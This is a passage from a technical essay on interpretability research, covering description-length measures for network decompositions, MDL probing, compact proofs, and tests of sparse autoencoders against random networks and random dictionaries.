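If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent with four times as many uses needs one more bit per number. Multiplying by the number of uses gives n log2 n.

That last step assumes that the sender describes the subcomponent again each time it is used. If the sender transmitted the whole dictionary once, the term would be log2 n per subcomponent, about 10 for the single one and 18 in total for the pair, and the penalty would discourage the split. The derivation therefore supports the penalty only if we want to explain each input in isolation. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

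Splitting a subcomponent always lowers this penalty, but the other requirements keep the method from splitting without end. If a mechanism were split into two full-strength copies, their sum would be twice the original weights, and if the copies had half strength, one alone would be too weak.

### Merging subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may involve several matrices, but a subcomponent belongs to only one. An appendix to the paper therefore groups subcomponents into larger components by minimising a description length, which produces a part-whole hierarchy inside the network. The cost of a grouping is

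Σ sᵢ (log2 k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions at which group i is active, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group is active wherever at least one of its members is. Each use takes a pointer of log2 k bits plus α for every subcomponent in the group.

The two terms apply to different receivers. Someone receiving explanations for a whole data set gets the dictionary once and then needs only pointers, while someone receiving the explanation of a single input also needs the contents of the active groups. The constant α sets the weight given to the second receiver.

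The procedure is as follows:

1. Put every subcomponent in a group of its own.
2. For every pair of groups, calculate how much merging them would change the cost.
3. Rank the pairs from the largest saving to the largest increase, and pick one at random with a probability proportional to e^(−0.2J), where J is 0 for the best pair, 1 for the next and so on. The best pair has an 18% chance, and the top five have 63% between them.
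4. Merge the pair and repeat until only one group remains.
5. Go back to the point where further mergers began to raise the cost, and keep the groups from that point.

The random choice helps the search escape groupings that no single merger can improve, but it also means the final grouping may not give the shortest description.

Merging groups i and j changes the cost by

(S − sᵢ − sⱼ) log2((k − 1)/k) + sᵢⱼ log2(k − 1) − (sᵢ + sⱼ) log2 k + α [sᵢⱼ(rᵢ + rⱼ) − sᵢrᵢ − sⱼrⱼ].

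Here S is the sum of all the sᵢ, and sᵢⱼ has to be the number of positions at which at least one of the two groups is active. The paper earlier defines sᵢⱼ as the number of positions at which both are active, but the formula would then favour merging any two equally common subcomponents.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups of one subcomponent each, every group is active at 100 positions, and α is 1. Two separate groups take 200 × 11 = 2,200 bits to describe. If they are active together at 80 positions, the merged group is active at 120 and takes 120 × 12 = 1,440 bits, so merging saves 760 bits. If they are active together at only 10 positions, the merged group takes 190 × 12 = 2,280 bits, 80 more than the separate groups.

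To choose α, Bushnaq and colleagues consider two equally common subcomponents and let c be the share of one's positions at which the other is also active. Merging then lowers the cost if

α < c/(1 − c) × log2(k)/2.

With about 10,000 subcomponents, setting α to 6.6 merges two of them when c exceeds 50%, and setting it to 60 merges them when c exceeds 90%. One can therefore choose how often two subcomponents must occur together to be merged, then calculate the α that gives that threshold.

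The rule leaves out the first term of the formula, the saving from slightly shorter pointers to all the other groups. In the example this saving is only 0.0014 bits per pointer, but over about 102,000 pointers it comes to 144 bits. The pair that overlaps at 10 positions is therefore merged, contrary to the rule. The effect is stronger for rare subcomponents. Two that are active at 10 positions each, and never together, would be merged at any α below about 7. A code with longer pointers for rarer groups, like the dictionary codes in Galbrun's survey, would not have this fault.

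The grouping depends heavily on α. If α is zero, the shortest description puts everything in one group, which needs no pointers. If α is the actual number of bits in a rank-one matrix, about 10,750 at 7 bits per number, two subcomponents merge only if c is above 99.9%. The researcher's choice of α therefore largely determines where the merging stops, although the data determine which pairs merge first.

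Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the resulting components, because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own, and they did not tune α carefully. So there is little evidence yet on whether a hierarchy built this way helps people understand a network. The clustering also counts only activity at the same token position. For example, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to verbs such as "is", and together they detect phrases like "it is". Because they are active on different words, the clustering is unlikely to join them.

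### A short list of parts and a simple computation

Even a perfect decomposition would describe only which parameters the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation itself, and they call the length of the parameter description a proxy for this. Suppose ten subcomponents feed into one layer. The list of them is equally long whether their effects add up or every pair interacts, but if every pair interacts, there are 45 interactions to understand. The diagrams in the paper show how strongly one part influences another, but not what function connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

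They know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Rank and frequency of use each measure one kind of complexity, but both may miss others. The length of the shortest program that performs the computation is one candidate, but no method can find it in general, and for subcomponents this small it would depend on the programming language.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

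Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that covers the structure of a network and the difficulty of understanding its parts. They treat the network as a diagram of components joined by wires. Its compositional description length is

L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation).

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the components. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to state how the components translate into terms a person understands.

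They prove that the shortest description of the explanation is no longer than this total. Anyone who has the components and the wiring can reconstruct what the whole network does, and anyone who also has the translation can derive the explanation from that. But a lower total does not guarantee a shorter explanation, so the theorem cannot be used to determine which of two decompositions leads to the simpler explanation.

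The paper has a worked example, a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Describing each weight takes 8 bits, and describing each component or wire takes 16. The paper reports no experiments on trained networks.

| Decomposition | Wiring | Components | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
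| Animal and colour parts, with a link between them | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same parts without the link | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest and the easiest to understand, but an even shorter one would score better on the measure. The animal part consists of two matrices, one after the other, and because the classifier is linear, they can be multiplied into a single smaller one. By my calculation, this reduces the total to 1,136 bits. The output stays the same, but the description no longer includes the intermediate step. The shortest description of what a network computes may therefore leave out how it computes it. Gauderis and colleagues have a stricter condition, which requires that each component can be reconstructed from the explanation, but it applies to the components of whichever decomposition one has chosen.

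Gauderis and colleagues call the interpretation cost subjective because it depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. For example, the function name vowel_regex helps a programmer but hardly anyone else. By their measure, a new decomposition is better only if it saves more bits in representation than it adds in interpretation, so comparing decompositions requires measuring both.

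They suggest avoiding the second measurement by choosing a code that always gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that are easier to interpret. Compression then makes a decomposition both shorter to describe and easier to interpret, but only because the code was chosen to rank decompositions this way. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they find sparse or low-dimensional components easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues hope that the regularities a capable model relies on are mostly ones that humans can understand, though their theorems do not assume this.

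### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it shortens a proof. This test doesn't require judging how easy the explanation is to understand. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A proof here is a calculation on a model's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations.

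Without any understanding of the model, the only proof is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. Gross and colleagues found that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number they attend to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses these findings to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst-case order. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the models work.

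| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Using an understanding of the model made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered its guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof in the table guarantees much less, because the explanation is not exact and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In a real model, small errors in different parts tend to cancel, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. Gross and colleagues identify this as a main obstacle to short proofs. Bushnaq's adversary exploits the same kind of noise.

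*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs to score the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method. These proofs have an advantage over a bit count because a wrong explanation cannot produce a good guarantee. But a proof that is short for a computer may still be unreadable to people. The method also needs an exact definition of the inputs and the score, which is easy to give for a task like finding the largest of four numbers but hard for open-ended conversation.

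### The search for complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need other ways to monitor it. Researchers also need to find out why models have misbehaved. The change of priorities is therefore only weak evidence that short, complete descriptions of large networks don't exist.

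Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, examined 500 randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. If the new figure holds for larger models, their neurons could serve as the list of parts, with no dictionary to learn. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this would guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a clear meaning on its own may do something quite different in combination with others.

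## Separating what a model has learned from what its data contain

If a concept hierarchy shortens the description of a language model's activations far more than any baseline does, the model may have learned the hierarchy. Four other explanations are also possible, and each needs a different test.

| Other explanation | Test that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| The structure is in the inputs | Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights |
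| The method of analysis created it | Repeat it with a random dictionary, or on random noise |
| The network encodes it but does not use it | Change the concept in the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted |
| Another hierarchy compresses equally well | Repeat the search from different starting points and compare the results |

The inputs alone can supply a lot of structure. A language model turns a word into the same list of numbers every time the word occurs, so even an untrained network responds to "sparrow" in much the same way throughout a text. A program can store that response as a concept even though the network has learned nothing about sparrows.

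### Counting the effort of reading out a label

Researchers had the same problem earlier with probes, which predict labels such as "noun" or "verb" from a network's activations. A large probe can memorise the answers, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the activations encode parts of speech. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang tested for this with control labels, giving each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels from language, yet probes sometimes predicted them as accurately as the real ones.

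Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code is a prequential code that works in blocks:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure.
2. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at log2 K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
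3. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next block with that probe.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, roughly doubling the number of labels each time, until the receiver has them all.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits. With one set of activations, the probe then needs only 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 240 bits. With another, it needs 0.9 bits per label in the second block, 0.6 in the third and 0.2 in the last, for a total of 390. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the second uses 150 more bits because it needed more training examples to get there.

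Voita and Titov tried this on part-of-speech labels for about 950,000 words, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Without a probe, encoding the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
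| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels. This layer holds one fixed list of numbers per word, with no information about the sentence. A random label depends only on the word, so a probe can memorise it, but whether "run" is a noun or a verb depends on the sentence. The code length was still shorter for the real labels, because memorising thousands of unrelated words takes many examples. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random labels at this layer, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real labels.

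A second code, which includes the probe's weights explicitly and removes unneeded units, gave similar results. The probes trained on real labels kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, and those trained on random labels kept 137 to 481.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights everywhere above layer 0. For parts of speech, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code became about 50% longer. The last column of the next table, calculated from their figures, shows what fraction of the trained layer's saving in code length over layer 0 the random layer also achieves.

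| Labels | Kilobits, layer 0 | Kilobits, random layer 1 | Kilobits, trained layer 1 | Saving without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Types of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |

For parts of speech, most of the saving needs no training in the upper layers. Random weights also mix in information from neighbouring words, which is often enough to tell a noun from a verb. However, the shares depend heavily on the code. They are 77%, 53% and 57% with the code that includes the weights. Under both codes, the trained layer saves more than the random one on all seven tasks in the study.

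Later work has supported the way Voita and Titov estimated the size of a probe. They took the total code length and subtracted the bits that the finished probe would need to encode the labels. Finzi and colleagues' simple estimate of epiplexity uses the same subtraction. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the remainder can serve as an upper bound on the description length of a network's parameters, in a code based on the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce. The estimate therefore depends on the probe's training procedure, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes of prequential codes in general.

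Other researchers question whether the effort needed to extract information should count at all. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing estimates how much information is accessible, and that using a simple probe is not enough to justify a conclusion. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a probe must be to extract it. A single code length combines these, so a long code may mean that the information is missing or that it is hard to extract. It is therefore better to report the bits for the probe and for the labels separately. The method is still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

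The labels can also come from a learned hierarchy, but only if someone assigns them based on the text, because labels taken from the activations would be easy to decode from them regardless of what the network had learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-network test to SAEs, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several untrained versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either with or without the trained word embeddings. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and then used them to judge whether the words marked in an example had activated the feature.

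The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. Explained variance was often similar too. All the SAEs had 32 active features per token, and SAEs for the same model size had dictionaries of the same size, so the standard SAE code would take about as many bits for a trained network as for a random one. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. Recurring words were evidently enough to produce features that a language model could describe.

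This is less surprising given how matrix multiplication works. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂), which is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random non-linear layers make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

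One measure, token entropy, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It is low if a feature responds to one or two words and high if it responds to many. Token entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed lower in random ones, so the random networks had describable features, but mostly for single words. The results may be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

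Two more measures, both from 2026, pass the test. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAEs for a random GPT-2 can get high description scores. But when they retrained the SAEs, many of the features for the trained network reappeared, and few of those for the random network did. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the dimensions of the activations, without an SAE. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions of them. In two of the random versions, none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third, 11 did.

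### How well a random dictionary does

One can also make part of the dictionary random, rather than the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some components held at or near their random starting values. These controls scored close to ordinary SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

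The control that did best overall was only partly random. It kept the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and its starting direction at 0.8 or more, which still allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A feature's direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it was unrelated to at the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixing the directions completely is a cleaner test, and it produced a much larger gap. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the causal editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6.

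This difference would show up in the description length. By the same rough estimate as for the Matryoshka SAE, the fixed dictionary needs about 1,700 more bits per token than the learned one to reach the same accuracy. The sender can define the fixed dictionary in almost no bits by transmitting the random seed that generates it, while a learned dictionary of this size takes about 1.2 billion bits at 7 bits per weight. The learned dictionary's savings per token offset those extra bits after about 700,000 tokens. A bit count can therefore show that a dictionary fits the activations better than a random one, but it may not show whether the network that produced them was trained.

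Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

Other controls have exposed similar problems:

- *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses SAE features to detect the effects of fine-tuning. The effect was just as clear with one set of random directions in place of the SAE, so the paper concludes that the detection is no evidence about learned features.
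- *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares measures of interpretability on an image model. Only the paper's own matching scores and one other measure clearly separated trained SAEs from both an untrained SAE and random activations.
- *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that an SAE for a small transformer explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the activations.

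### Do repeated runs find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different but equally good dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions.

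Agreement fell as dictionaries grew. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used a dictionary of only 15 entries, reports that 93% of features matched across five runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and matched their features by a looser standard that compares only the decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. More training reduced the share of these unstable features until it levelled off at around 8%. The stable features contributed much more to the network's predictions. Removing them did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for the unstable features being active less often.

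The unstable features still captured some real structure. Any two different directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so different runs may learn different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 too, the unstable features from different runs spanned much the same region. For such a region, a block of several dimensions, like those of Fel and colleagues, would be a more reproducible concept than any single direction.

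Separately trained networks can differ in a similar way. The SAE in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* failed completely on other networks with the same design and training, but applying a single rotation to their activations restored nearly all its accuracy. *PhysSAE* (2026) finds that, in networks that solve physics equations, individual features vary between SAE runs, but a measure of how localised their causal effects are remains stable across networks. A conclusion based on features can therefore hold even if the choice of features is arbitrary.

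Agreement between runs is limited evidence because a fault caused by their shared training objective, such as absorption, can appear in all of them. Two features can also point in similar directions but affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect when removed.

### Information that a network encodes but does not use

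*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network's activations can include information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A hierarchy that describes this leftover information saves as many bits as one that describes information the network is about to use, because the bit count does not depend on later processing.

Recent experiments show that a model may make little use of information that a probe can decode. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Linear probes could decode many facts about the puzzle from the activations, but removing the probes' directions often hurt performance no more than removing random ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the SAE features most important to a probe overlapped only weakly with those that most affected a model's true-or-false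 answers. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed far more answers than removing the same number that were important only to the probe.

More data does not necessarily help. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fitted ordinary linear probes to a toy transformer using exhaustive data. The probes predicted the target, but changing the activations along the probes' directions did not have the expected effect. The paper suggests adjusting a probe's training until such changes work as well as possible.

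Most evaluations still leave out this step. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of natural-language descriptions of neurons and features, lists ten studies that score a description by how well it predicts activations, but only three that intervene and look at the output.

Interventions can also mislead. In the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a program searches for a set of features to change so that a model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. With 73,728 features to choose from, the program can succeed even with a partly random dictionary. Success shows that some combination of features can produce the edit, not that any feature represents countries. A stricter test would specify beforehand which feature to change and what should happen. A lack of effect is also inconclusive,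 because another part of the network may carry the same information.

### Chunks in a network's activity

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, combine concept learning with interventions. Wu also led the work on HVM, and this project looks for chunks in a network's activity instead of its input. A chunk here is a pattern that recurs in some of the neurons, defined by their average activity and the largest deviation that still counts as the same pattern. There are three ways to find such chunks:

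- **Small networks.** Replace each neuron's activity with the number of the nearest typical value, so that the network's state becomes a string of digits. Then repeatedly merge frequent neighbouring states, much as byte-pair encoding merges tokens.
- **Known concepts.** Average the activity at every occurrence of a word such as "cheese", and keep the neurons that vary little between occurrences.
- **Unknown concepts.** Learn a dictionary (2,000 entries per layer for Llama 3) in which every activation vector has one entry that is as similar to it as possible.

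In a small recurrent network trained on sequences containing ABCD, replacing the current state with the one for A, B or C changed the next prediction to match. In Llama 3, setting the "cheese" neurons to their average values steered the text towards cheese, and setting them to zero could make the model avoid the word even when the prompt led towards it. This is direct evidence that the neurons influence the output. But the main text gives only a few words as examples and reports no comparison with random sets of neurons, so it is hard to tell how specific the effect is.

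In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, learning made the description of a network's activity longer, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use compression to measure what a model has learned. Their main experiments measure length by counting chunks rather than bits. They trained a recurrent network on the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, separated by runs of E. After CD, the next letter is E if the word was ABCD and A if it was CDAB, so the network has to distinguish the CD in ABCD from the CD in CDAB. Describing the trained network's activity took more chunks, and more kinds of chunk, than describing an untrained network's.

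The total description lengths of a trained and an untrained network cannot simply be compared, because a network that gave the same response to every input would have the shortest description. It is fairer to compare compression gains, measuring each network's gain against a baseline on its own activations.

### A combined test

The following test combines the methods above. It is not a published procedure, and all its results are hypothetical. Suppose a hierarchical SAE for a language model has a general feature for animals, and separate features for birds and fish that are active only when the animal feature is. The claim to test is that the model has learned this hierarchy and uses it.

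To measure held-out compression, the researcher freezes the dictionary, encodes activations from new text, and counts the bits for the pointers, strengths and exceptions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. The hierarchy takes 1,240 bits per token, compared with 1,300 for a flat dictionary of the same size that encodes each feature separately.

**Untrained networks.** The researcher repeats everything, including the learning, on B networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such a comparison as a statistical test, with

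p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The 19 random networks gain 10 to 35 bits, and none reaches 60, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If they had also gained around 60 bits, the text alone could have explained the result.

**Agreement across runs.** Both gains are measured over the whole dictionary, so they do not show whether any particular link is real. To test individual links, the researcher trains four more SAEs on the original network and checks whether each has matching features with the same links between them. The links from "animal" to "bird" and "fish" appear in all five SAEs. A link from "bird" to "words starting with sp" appears in only one, so the researcher drops it.

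The same activations could also fit a flat code with the features "bird" and "other animal", which can take exactly as many bits as the hierarchy. But the two codes predict different answers when a researcher removes a feature and asks the model whether sparrows and trout breathe and whether sparrows have feathers.

| Feature removed | If the model uses the hierarchy | If the model uses "bird" and "other animal" |
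|---|---|---|
| General animal feature | Worse on breathing for sparrows and trout | Worse on breathing for trout only |
| Bird feature | Worse on feathers only | Worse on feathers and on breathing for sparrows |

Suppose that removing the general feature lowers accuracy on breathing by 30 percentage points for trout but only 4 for sparrows, and that removing random directions of the same size lowers it by 3. The hierarchy passes the first three tests, since it compresses new data, depends on training and recurs in every run. It fails the last because the model apparently does not use a general animal feature for birds. The researcher should still check for absorption, in which the bird feature's direction contains part of the animal direction, because it could produce the same result.

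Researchers have carried out each of the four tests in some form, but no published study seems to have applied all four to one hierarchy. Voita and Titov counted bits for trained and random networks, but for labels that people had assigned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks without counting bits. Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement across runs and the effect of removing stable features, but not whether links between features recur. Chanin and colleagues removed individual features and measured the effect on the model's answers.

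The example needs a moderate amount of computing. It uses 24 hierarchical SAEs, five for the trained network and one for each random network, plus a flat SAE for each of these. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics processor, for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. At that rate, the 48 SAEs would take about 24 days on one processor, or somewhat longer because hierarchical SAEs are slower to train.
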